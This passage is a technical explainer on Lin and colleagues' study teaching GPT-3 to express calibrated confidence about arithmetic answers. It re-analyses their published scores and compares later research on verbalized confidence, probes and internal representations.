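| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | any prime number smaller than 100; two numbers that sum to 25; a multiple of 7 between 80 and 99 |

In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the Add-subtract group and tested it on the other two groups. The training group has seven tasks, but plain addition and subtraction, each in two wordings ("109 - 3" and "24 less than 96"), make up 96 of its 109 sub-tasks. Adding three numbers is a single sub-task, so it accounts for less than 1% of the training examples.

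### Why arithmetic?

Lin and colleagues wanted a subject where GPT-3 could not appear calibrated by copying how people express doubt. They note that GPT-3 does better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on questions like 2 × 3 × 7.

OpenAI had already measured this weakness when it introduced the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right when the prompt included some worked examples. Without examples (the zero-shot setting), it got 76.9% right, according to the figures collected in *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022). Its zero-shot accuracy was 34.2% on three-digit addition and 48.3% on three-digit subtraction, although most people find subtraction harder. It was right less than 10% of the time on expressions with three one-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8).

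Lin and colleagues used the zero-shot setting, and their training examples contain similar reversals. GPT-3 correctly answered 36% of sums like 6 + 5 + 7, 44% of questions like "What is 7 less than 58?" and 67% of questions like 517 − 898. A person would probably rank the difficulty of these three in the opposite order. A model that copied human doubts would be most confident about 6 + 5 + 7, which GPT-3 incorrectly answered as 17.

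Arithmetic would be a poor choice for such a test today because current models make too few mistakes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google multi-step calculations, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result. Nearly all the models were highly accurate and well calibrated.

### From one sum to a training example

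One published example is "What is 952 − 55?" GPT-3 first answers it zero-shot with greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, and correctly gives 897. Lin and colleagues keep this answer fixed for the rest of the study. The fine-tuned model only adds a confidence level, so a better calibration score cannot come from better arithmetic.

The next step is to find a percentage for the model to learn. Lin and colleagues generate 100 questions from the same sub-task, collect GPT-3's answers and count how many are right. For a sub-task $T$, the accuracy is

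$$\hat p_T = \mathbb{E}_{q \in T}\bigl[\mathbb{I}(a_M)\bigr]$$

where $q$ is a question, $a_M$ is GPT-3's answer to it, and $\mathbb{I}(a_M)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence label is this accuracy as a percentage, rounded down to a whole number:

$$\text{label} = \lfloor 100\,\hat p_T \rfloor$$

With 100 answers, the percentage is already a whole number, so rounding doesn't change it. The label for the sub-task that contains 952 − 55 is 61%.

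The completed training example has the question, the answer 897 and the word "Confidence:" as its input, and "61%" as its output. The other 99 questions in the sub-task get the same output, including those that GPT-3 answered wrongly. In their slides on the study, Lin and colleagues call this accuracy a "proxy objective" because it stands in for the unknown chance that a particular answer is right. They acknowledge that the label can be too low for an easy question in a hard sub-task.

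The 109 training sub-tasks had 100 questions each, for a total of 10,900 examples, which Lin and colleagues report as about 10,000. They stopped training after roughly 2,700 examples, when further training no longer helped. The labels were mostly low percentages. The median accuracy across the training sub-tasks was 21%, and the most common accuracies were close to zero.

The labels are also less precise than their two digits suggest. If GPT-3's long-run accuracy on a sub-task is 61%, its accuracy on a sample of 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, so another sample could easily have produced a label of 56% or 66%. These random errors should partly cancel out over the 109 sub-tasks.

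At test time, the fine-tuned model receives a new question with the original GPT-3's answer and writes a percentage. It has no access to the accuracy figures, so it must base the percentage on the question and answer alone.

### Percentages, words and first names

Lin and colleagues also trained a version that uses five labels instead of percentages. Each label covers a range of 20 percentage points, and they score it as the midpoint of that range, so the five values are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. An accuracy of 61%, for example, falls between 60% and 80%, so it becomes 70%. This rounding loses up to ten points of precision, though much of that precision was noise.

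Lin and colleagues used five first names with no natural order as labels throughout: "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". They found that these worked very slightly better than "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". The paper's illustrations still show "Confidence: Medium", and one pairs "Medium" with 61%, which should be "high" by the paper's own ranges.

The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so the advantage of the names may be due to chance. If there is a small real effect, the reason may be that models already have habits in how they use familiar words, which training has to undo. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three recent open models, before any confidence training, stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. A model would have no such habit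 of using a name like "dan" to state confidence. This is only a guess, because GPT-3 was an older and different kind of model. Either way, the usual meanings of "low" and "high" gave GPT-3 no visible help.

According to the abstract, GPT-3 can express uncertainty "in natural language", for example as "high confidence". That claim is weakened by the experiments with words, where the output was a first name that nobody could interpret without a key. In that version, GPT-3 is better described as a classifier that learned to write a particular token for each of five classes. The experiments do show that fine-tuning can attach calibrated probabilities to arbitrary pieces of text.

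The percentages differ in that a reader knows what 61% means without a key, but it is less clear that the model used their ordinary meaning. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote a percentage only if that exact percentage had appeared in training. A person who learned from examples of 61% and 63% could easily say 62%, so GPT-3 may have treated the percentages as separate labels too. The evidence is not conclusive, because fine-tuning makes any output missing from the training examples less likely, whether or not the model represents percentages as quantities.

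Later researchers have openly treated the labels as a matter of choice. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, trained models to write one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They call the wording for each level arbitrary and say they used readable phrases to make the output easy to interpret. *ConfTuner* (2025) treats the number after "Confidence:" as a choice from a fixed set, either 0 to 100 or 0 to 9, and computes the model's probabilities over that set alone. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) trains two new tokens instead of using ordinary words, one for confident answers and one for unconfident ones.

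Readable labels, like hedges, mean different things to different people. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* criticizes Lin and colleagues for assigning a fixed probability to a phrase such as "high confidence", because people use it for a range, perhaps 80–100%. A name like "dan" avoids this problem because its only meaning is the one the researchers gave it.

Lin and colleagues prefer that a model express confidence in language, not only because the output is readable but also because they want the model to be able to answer "How sure are you about what you just said?", adopt a person's scale from 1 to 5, and decide when its doubts are worth mentioning. These abilities all require a model to use confidence words flexibly and with their usual meanings. In their experiments, they trained GPT-3 on one fixed format, with a confidence level after every answer, and did not test any of these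 abilities.

When a model chooses from a fixed set of confidence labels, its choice can still reflect information about the particular answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to rate its confidence in its answers using set phrases. They copied the model's internal state from just after a low-confidence answer to the same point after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The internal state also explained differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not. Gemma had not gone through Lin and colleagues' training, so this does not establish what GPT-3's percentages were based on.

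### Two signals from the model's probabilities

Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3's written confidence with two signals taken from its token probabilities. The first, the answer logit, is the normalized log-probability that the original GPT-3 assigns to its own answer, such as "897". It requires no training but, like any probability of a string, is a poor guide when a question has many correct answers.

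The second signal, the indirect logit, comes from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to judge answers. Lin and colleagues trained it on the same 100 questions per sub-task and the same fixed answers, each followed by "True/false:" and the correct verdict. They then used the log-probability of the token "True" as its confidence measure.

| Signal | What the researchers read | Label for 952 − 55 = 897 | Label for 6 + 5 + 7 = 17 |
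|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized probability | The text after "Confidence:" | 61% | 36% |
| Answer logit | The log-probability of the answer's text | None | None |
| Indirect logit | The log-probability of "True" | True | False |

The indirect logit can learn from single verdicts because its training minimizes log loss (also called cross-entropy loss), the same measure that scored BlenderBot's calibrator. If the model gives "True" a probability $p$ for a set of answers of which a share $\pi$ are right, the average loss is

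$$-\pi \ln p - (1-\pi)\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = \pi$. Suppose 61% of the answers in a sub-task are right and nothing in the questions or answers helps to tell which. Training then pushes the probability of "True" towards 61%, the same figure that the other method supplies as a label. If there is a clue, the probability can move above or below 61% for individual answers. For example, GPT-3 often forgot to carry a 1, so sums that involve no carrying might deserve more confidence than the rest of their sub-task.

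To teach GPT-3 to write a figure such as "61%" by supervised fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues had to calculate the figure beforehand. Suppose they had instead labelled each right answer "100%" and each wrong one "0%". For questions it answers correctly 61% of the time, the model could learn to give "100%" a probability of 61%. But greedy decoding always picks the more probable label, so the model would write "100%" every time, and the reader would not see the correct figure, which would exist only in the token probabilities.

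They chose supervised fine-tuning because it was easier to do through OpenAI's programming interface, but they considered reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and learns from rewards, more principled and flexible. The reward could come from a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, so the model could learn to state percentages from individual answers marked right or wrong. By 2026, reinforcement learning for stated confidence was established enough that Wang and colleagues could test their method on top of five existing versions.

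Written percentages and the indirect logit differ in both form and training labels. GPT-3 was trained to write percentages using its average accuracy on each sub-task, while the indirect logit is a token probability trained on whether each answer was correct. If one is better calibrated, either difference could be the cause, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of putting confidence into words.

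## Did GPT-3's percentages hold up on unfamiliar questions?

GPT-3's percentages held up on one of two unfamiliar groups of questions. After training on addition and subtraction, the model gave better confidence levels than any alternative on questions with several right answers. On multiplication and division, its percentages were less well calibrated than a single fixed number. Lin and colleagues describe both results as reasonable generalization, which is fair for the first group but generous for the second.

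### New operations and a new level of difficulty

The test questions differed from the training questions in both content and difficulty. They asked for products, remainders, percentages and primes, and the Multi-answer questions accepted more than one answer. GPT-3's median accuracy across sub-tasks was 21% on the Add-subtract training group, slightly lower on Multiply-divide, and 65% on Multi-answer.

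The change in difficulty matters because a calibrated model's average confidence has to rise and fall with its accuracy. GPT-3 had learned from labels that were mostly low, and it could infer that the Multi-answer questions were easier only from each question and answer.

GPT-3 risked being underconfident on Multi-answer. Earlier studies mostly faced the opposite problem. For instance, the question-answering system that Kamath and colleagues studied was overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

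### The scores

Scores in the table below are multiplied by 100, so an MSE of 22.0 is a Brier score of 0.220. Lower scores are better. The constant baseline gives every test question the same probability, the one that would have scored best on the training questions.

| Signal | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
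| Written percentages | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Written words (five labels) | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |

GPT-3's written percentages ranked first on Multi-answer and last on Multiply-divide by both MSE and calibration error. Lin and colleagues say that the percentages match the constant baseline on Multiply-divide. That is true of the MSE, but the percentages' calibration error was more than twice the baseline's.

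The answer logit did badly on Multi-answer, where a question's many right answers split the probability between them. But it had the best MSE of all on Multiply-divide, where each question has one right answer, even though it was untrained.

The five-label version was more even. Its MSE was seven points worse than the percentages' on Multi-answer and almost three points better on Multiply-divide. Lin and colleagues say that words and numbers performed similarly, and the two versions tended to succeed and fail on the same sub-tasks. Still, the seven-point gap is more than half of the percentages' lead over the constant baseline. If changing the labels can move the score that far, small differences in this table deserve little weight. The scores also have no margins of error, and Multi-answer contains only 16 sub-tasks.

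The comparison with the indirect logit has another weakness. Lin and colleagues could limit overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) when they trained GPT-3 to write percentages, by stopping once the MSE on the training questions stopped improving. They had no such check for the indirect logit, and they suggest that overfitting explains its poor result on Multi-answer. The indirect logit still had excellent calibration on Multiply-divide, so a trained token probability can transfer to new questions too.

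### What a well-chosen constant would have scored

The constant baseline is a weak comparison on Multi-answer because it is fixed at the training group's accuracy. A constant set at the test group's own accuracy would be a fairer comparison. Nobody could use it in practice without knowing the answers, but it shows how much of a score depends on average confidence alone. Lin and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from their baseline scores.

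Let $a$ be GPT-3's accuracy on a test group and $c$ the constant, which is its accuracy on the training group. Then the constant scores

$$\text{MSE} = a(1-a) + (a-c)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{MAD} = |a-c|$$

The first term is the base-rate variance, which is also what a constant set exactly at $a$ would score. Subtracting the squared MAD from the MSE gives this term directly:

$$\text{Multi-answer: } 0.341 - 0.311^2 \approx 0.244 \qquad \text{Multiply-divide: } 0.153 - 0.085^2 \approx 0.146$$

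Solving $a(1-a) = 0.146$ gives an accuracy of about 18% on Multiply-divide (the other solution, 82%, is impossible because GPT-3 did worse on Multiply-divide than in training). Adding the 8.5-point gap gives a training accuracy of about 26%, and adding another 31.1 points gives about 57% on Multi-answer. A second set of baseline scores, from an experiment that used Multiply-divide for training, gives the same three accuracies.

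So the best possible constant would have an MSE of 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide. The next table shows the difference between each signal's MSE and that of the constant.

| Signal | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Written percentages | 2.4 better | 0.9 worse |
| Written words | 4.6 worse | 1.9 better |
| Answer logit | 13.0 worse | 4.2 better |
| Indirect logit | 9.3 worse | 2.9 better |
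| Constant baseline | 9.7 worse | 0.7 worse |

The written percentages beat the constant baseline by 12.1 points on Multi-answer. Stating GPT-3's accuracy on that group, 57%, for every question would have gained 9.7 of those points, or 80%. No constant could have gained the other 2.4 points.

Sorting right answers from wrong ones improved GPT-3's score by more than those 2.4 points, but its percentages were still at the wrong level, which offset part of the improvement. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy, plus the base-rate variance, minus the resolution, which measures the sorting. The average gap was 16.4 points, so the mean squared gap must be at least $0.164^2$, or 2.7 on the table's scale. With a base-rate variance of 24.4 and a score of 22.0, the resolution must be at least $24.4 + 2.7 - 22.0 = 5.1$.

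Therefore, at most 7.0 of the 12.1 points come from a better level of confidence, and at least 5.1 come from sorting. A resolution of 5.1 is modest: about a fifth of the base-rate variance, compared with just over a third for the imaginary speaker who stated 80% and 20%.

By the same arithmetic, the Multiply-divide result looks less like a complete failure. The squared gap there was at least 3.6, so the resolution was at least 2.7. GPT-3's percentages carried some information about which answers were right, but the gap between those percentages and its actual accuracy cancelled the benefit.

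### Too little confidence on easier questions

Lin and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model was underconfident on Multi-answer and much better calibrated on questions like those in training. Its average stated confidence on Multi-answer cannot differ from its accuracy of 57% by more than the MAD, so that average was at least 41%, compared with a training average of 26%. GPT-3 had moved about half of the way to the right level, or further, on types of question it had never seen in training. A model that gave the same number every time could not have made this shift, so it is the best evidence in the study that the skill carried over.

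On Multiply-divide, GPT-3's confidence level should have dropped from 26% to 18%. With accuracy that low, its confidence could differ from its accuracy by an average of 19 points only if it was overconfident on at least some questions.

GPT-3 appeared to write only percentages it had seen in training, which may have worsened its calibration. Lin and colleagues suggest that this explains their jagged calibration curves. They also averaged over GPT-3's likely percentages instead of taking only the most likely one, which allows values in between. The MAD on Multi-answer improved from 16.4 to 14.6, but on Multiply-divide it hardly changed, from 19.0 to 18.9. Rounding to familiar percentages was therefore a small part of the problem.

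How often each label appeared in training probably mattered more. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Multiply-divide and tested it on the other two groups.

| Signal (trained on Multiply-divide) | Add-subtract MSE | Add-subtract MAD | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 20.1 | 8.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Written percentages | 17.0 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
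| Written words | 16.4 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Answer logit (untrained) | 15.5 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Indirect logit | 17.3 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 49.9 |

On Add-subtract, both versions in which GPT-3 wrote out its confidence did better than giving every question the same confidence, which would have scored 19.4 at best. Accuracy differs by only about eight points between the two groups of questions, so GPT-3's average confidence hardly had to change.

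On Multi-answer, Lin and colleagues again say that verbalized probability generalized reasonably well and outperformed the other methods. The five-label version did outperform them but was still six points worse than the best constant. The written percentages had a slightly better MSE than the answer logit, but a worse MAD than even the constant baseline. If the percentages were too low throughout, they averaged about 17%, almost exactly GPT-3's 18% accuracy on its training questions. In that case, their average did not rise at all, although accuracy rose to 57%.

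Lin and colleagues note that probabilities above 50% were rare in this training set, while most Multi-answer tasks required them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an extreme case of the same problem in Gemma 3, a small open model. Nearly all of its 1,107 training examples had the label 95%, so the model could most easily reduce its training loss by ignoring the question and always writing 95%. A training set with 729 examples labelled 5% and 963 labelled 95% forced the model to distinguish between questions, though it mostly learned to choose between the two extremes.

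### From sums to medicine and law

All of GPT-3's test questions were short arithmetic problems. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty shifted a lot but that the content and format "did not shift much", and they suggest trying history, biology, long answers and forecasting. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) reports the closest modern test of this kind.

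Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to give an answer followed by a confidence score between 0 and 1. The training questions were school maths problems (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA) and expert multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro).

To make the labels, Steyvers and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. This share is called the consistency score, $s$. Models often repeat the same wrong answer, so the researchers replaced the score with the accuracy they had measured for all questions with that score, and added a little noise:

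$$\hat c = a(s) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \text{ between } -0.05 \text{ and } 0.05$$

On the expert questions, for example, agreement among eight out of ten answers might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%, so the label would be close to 0.35. Two questions of the same type could therefore get different labels, whereas Lin and colleagues gave every question in a sub-task the same label. The noise in the labels was meant to stop the model from memorizing a few values, as GPT-3 had apparently done. With the noise, the fine-tuned model used more distinct confidence values.

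The results for GPT-4.1-mini are below. For each of the first three sets, the model had trained on other questions from that set. For the last three, it had trained on all three training collections but on no questions from the set being tested, although the expert questions in training included some on law and health.

| Test questions | Accuracy before training | AUROC before and after | Calibration error before and after |
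|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 21% | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.04 |
| Expert multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 30% | 0.52, 0.68 | 0.61, 0.05 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 49% | 0.75, 0.83 | 0.41, 0.08 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 69% | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.23, 0.18 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 58% | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.33, 0.20 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.18 |

Most of the fall in calibration error on school maths, from 0.75 to 0.04, came from correcting the model's average confidence. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini nearly always stated a confidence around 0.85 to 0.95, on questions it got right about a fifth of the time. (Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately removed some of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, which lowered the accuracy.) Stating 0.21 for every question would have reduced the calibration error to zero.

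In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with one method on maths problems had a calibration error of just 0.023, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.508).

GPT-4.1-mini did better, with its AUROC on school maths rising to 0.76. Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much knowing the stated confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. On school maths, this reduction rose from zero to 16%.

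The gains were smaller on the three unfamiliar sets (medicine, law and misconceptions), where AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.06. Llama's AUROC rose more in medicine, from 0.54 to 0.71, but only from 0.66 to 0.67 on misconceptions.

On the misconceptions set, calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.08 to 0.18 for Llama. Both models got about 80% of these questions right, far more than in the training collections. They may have been underconfident, as GPT-3 was on Multi-answer, but calibration error alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

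Steyvers and colleagues also trained models on one set of questions and tested them on another, which is closer to Lin and colleagues' design. After training on school maths alone, GPT-4.1-mini was less overconfident on trivia, and its calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.10. But its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, slipped from 0.75 to 0.71.

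Training on trivia and testing on maths went worse. The calibration error fell only to 0.38, partly because the training had cut the model's maths accuracy from 21% to 6%. That could not happen to GPT-3 in the earlier study, because Lin and colleagues kept its answers fixed. An error of 0.38 at 6% accuracy suggests an average confidence of about 44%, not far from the model's accuracy on trivia.

Finlay and colleagues tested a much larger shift, and the level of confidence again failed to adjust. They trained models with reinforcement learning on maths problems, and the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, got 82% of similar problems right. Its calibration error was 0.022 on those and 0.025 on graduate-level science questions, where it was right 58% of the time, so calibration could transfer very well to a different subject. On trivia the error was 0.111. But on SimpleQA, a set of factual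 questions, the model was right only 5% of the time and the error was 0.399. Its Brier score there was 0.214, worse than the score of about 0.05 it would have got by always saying "5%". The model badly overstated its confidence in its answers but still ranked them better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.673. Kadavath and colleagues had similar trouble keeping P(IK) calibrated on new tasks.

### Choosing between two questions

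A model that can estimate its chance of answering one question correctly should also be able to tell which of two questions it is more likely to get right. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by showing the model pairs of questions and asking which one it was more confident of answering correctly. For pairs in which it got one right and one wrong, they counted how often it had picked the one it got right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

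Training GPT-4.1-mini to state confidence scores did not reliably improve these choices. The model's success rate rose from 66% to 74% in medicine and from 70% to 74% in law, but fell from 75% to 68% on school maths and from 47% to 44% on misconceptions. Llama's rates changed by at most four points on every set. Training on the choices did not improve the confidence scores either. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for stated confidence fell slightly in medicine and on misconceptions and did not change in law.

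Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned the two tasks as separate routines. When they trained GPT-4.1-mini on both at once, its AUROC on the three unfamiliar sets was 0.03 or 0.04 higher than after training on scores alone. Llama's AUROC rose in medicine and law but fell on misconceptions.

On school maths, however, GPT-4.1-mini already picked the right question in 75% of pairs before any training, although its stated scores were close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.53. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Steyvers and colleagues used only pairs of questions with different consistency scores, which are probably easier to tell apart. But the model evidently had some information about its chances of being right that its scores did not reflect. Training raised the AUROC of the scores to 0.76, about the same as the model's accuracy on the pairs before training.

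The failure to transfer between tasks matters because Lin and colleagues hoped to build a model that could talk about its confidence in whatever form a person asked for. Transfer may not fail for every pair of tasks. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model to decide whether to answer a question or delegate it. The training labels were only "answer" or "delegate", yet the model's stated confidence also improved in a separate test. That test compared stated confidence with the model's own uncertainty among the answer options, so a model can improve on it without getting better at predicting whether its answers are correct.

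## Had GPT-3 learned more than which sums are hard?

GPT-3's calibrated confidence carried over to some new kinds of question. Lin and colleagues suggest this happened because GPT-3 already represented something about its chance of being right before they fine-tuned it, and training taught it to put this into words. They call these representations "latent" because the original model was poorly calibrated and so did not seem to be using them.

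The paper's claim that GPT-3 was being honest depends on the model having learned more than which sums are hard. If a model has learned only that it usually gets long sums wrong, its stated confidence reflects a fact about long sums that anyone with its test results could also report. The abstract claims evidence of latent representations, but the main text calls that evidence tentative. It consists of two controls meant to exclude simpler explanations, a test on GPT-3's embeddings, and the finding that 50 examples in a prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning.

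### Was GPT-3 copying its token probabilities?

The original GPT-3 assigned a probability, the answer logit, to each answer it gave, and the fine-tuned model could simply have learned to write that probability down. The Multi-answer results are evidence against this. The answer logit had an MSE of 37.4, compared with 22.0 for the written percentages (scores are again multiplied by 100). If the logit was too low throughout, it averaged about 23% on answers that were right 57% of the time. The written percentages averaged at least 41%, so GPT-3 was not copying the logit.

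Lin and colleagues also compared the signals on Multiply-divide. They calculated each signal's MSE on every sub-task and checked whether the signals did badly on the same ones. The two versions that wrote out their confidence agreed closely with each other, but their correlation with the answer logit was only moderate. (The paper shows this as scatter plots, without coefficients.)

This second result is weak evidence because it correlates the signals' errors instead of their confidence levels. On a sub-task that GPT-3 always gets wrong, any signal that stays low will have low error, so two unrelated signals can have similar errors. Conversely, a rescaled copy of the logit could have quite different errors from the original.

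GPT-3 may still have based its stated confidence partly on its token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this more directly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, by predicting its stated confidence from those probabilities. Six summary statistics of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Gemma's internal state just after the answer explained another 38%.

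### Would a simple rule do as well?

GPT-3 might instead have learned a rule of thumb, such as giving low confidence to questions with large numbers. To test this, Lin and colleagues used a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability. They trained it on the Add-subtract questions, with the same target percentages as GPT-3. Its features were the number of digits in the question's integers, the operation and the number format.

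| Source of confidence | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, five labels | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3, percentages | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Regression on simple features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

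The paper compares the regression with the five-label version of GPT-3, although it labels that row only "verbalized probability". This version did clearly better than the regression on Multiply-divide. On Multi-answer, its MSE was only 0.7 points lower, though its calibration error was much lower. The percentage version's MSE was lower than the regression's by 7.7 points on Multi-answer and 2.2 on Multiply-divide. These results support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the regression can't fully explain GPT-3's results.

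On Multi-answer, however, the regression's main problem was its overall level of confidence. Its calibration error was almost the same as the constant baseline's, but its MSE was 4.4 points lower. A constant cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so the regression must have gained at least 4.4 points by separating them. The same arithmetic gives at least 1.2 points for the five-label GPT-3 and 5.1 for the percentage version. These are only minimums, so the published scores do not establish that GPT-3 was better than the regression at separating right answers from wrong ones on Multi-answer.

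The regression was also at a disadvantage because the Add-subtract set contains no multiplication, division or primes, so it could not learn how hard these are. GPT-3's original training data almost certainly included all three, so a general sense of which arithmetic is difficult could have been enough for it to beat the regression.

The features also left out GPT-3's answer. In one published example, GPT-3 is asked for the number that is 247 less than 4,895 and answers 2,352. That answer is obviously far too small, but the regression used only the question.

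### What the embeddings contain

An embedding is a list of numbers with which a model represents a piece of text. Lin and colleagues obtained one for each question together with GPT-3's answer, and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the answer was right. A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

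$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A predictor this simple can compute very little, so if it succeeds, the embedding probably already contained the information in an accessible form.

The probe's MSE on Multiply-divide was 14.0, between the scores of the two GPT-3 versions. But the best constant prediction would have scored 14.6, only slightly worse. On Multi-answer, the probe did worse than the regression on simple features. Lin and colleagues claim that the probe generalized only for Multiply-divide.

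"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also plots the Multiply-divide embeddings in two dimensions, where right and wrong answers fall into fairly separate regions. This projection had to be trained, and the separation improved over five passes through the data. Because GPT-3's accuracy varies widely between sub-tasks, an embedding that recorded only the type of question and the size of its numbers would separate many right answers from wrong ones without representing uncertainty.

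The embeddings also came from a different model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to judge whether texts have similar meanings. Lin and colleagues expect the original GPT-3 to give similar results, but they did not test it or the model that wrote the percentages.

Even a perfect probe on the right model would show only that the information is available. The model might not use it when it writes a confidence level. In Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues could read both the correctness of an answer and the model's confidence from many positions in the text, but changing the internal state at some of these positions had no effect on the confidence Gemma stated.

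The controls therefore show that GPT-3 was neither simply copying the answer's probability nor applying a rule based on digits, operation and format. It could still have acquired a much richer sense of difficulty in its original training, and learned to attach percentages to it during fine-tuning. This would be a latent representation that existed before fine-tuning, as Lin and colleagues propose, but it would describe the questions and not GPT-3's uncertainty about its own answers. The fine-tuning labels did little to teach GPT-3 about that uncertainty, because right and wrong answers in a sub-task had the same label.

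### Inside models that state their confidence

Researchers have since looked inside open models for the kind of unused information Lin and colleagues had in mind. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had each one answer every question 50 times to measure how often it was right. In Qwen2.5, a probe's output correlated at 0.80 with this success rate, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

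A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated. Its weights were almost at right angles to the first probe's, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). If the two probes had relied on the same information, their weights should have pointed in similar directions. A different way of finding the two directions gave a similarity of up to 0.26, which is still weak. The model evidently made little use of the information about its accuracy when stating its confidence.

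For each question, Miao and Ungar then shifted the model's internal state along the direction for stated confidence, by an amount chosen to bring the stated figure close to the first probe's estimate. On maths problems, this cut the calibration error from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning may have linked a similar estimate to stated confidence in GPT-3. But the first probe read the model's state before the model began to answer, so its estimate could have reflected the difficulty of the question.

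Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared a model before and after it learned to state calibrated confidence. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on the stated confidence $p$:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 2p - p^2 = 1 - (1-p)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -p^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

This is the Brier penalty plus a bonus of 1 for a right answer. With training, the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed (34.5% to 35.8%). The share of the model's wrong answers given with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

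Training changed the model's token probabilities almost only at the digit that states the confidence. At that position, the similarity between the model's internal representations before and after training stayed close to 1 (identical) in every layer. The same measure fell in the later layers when the researchers instead trained the model to flag uncertain steps during its reasoning, so it can detect larger changes. Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpened a structure the model already had. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation well, though the similarity measure does not show whether the structure concerns the answer or only the question.

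Kumaran and colleagues come closer to settling that for Gemma. They asked it to rate an answer from 0 to 9 and blocked the flow of information between particular positions in the text. Blocking the direct flow from the question and answer to the position that produces the rating changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. Blocking the flow to that position from the line break just after the answer changed up to 21%. Blocking the flow from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, and this effect came in earlier layers.

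Gemma therefore seems to assess its answer right after reading it, store the result at the line break and retrieve it when asked for a rating. Changing the internal state just before the answer had no effect on the rating. A model that rated only the difficulty of the question could do so before the answer.

### The question, the answer or the model's own consistency?

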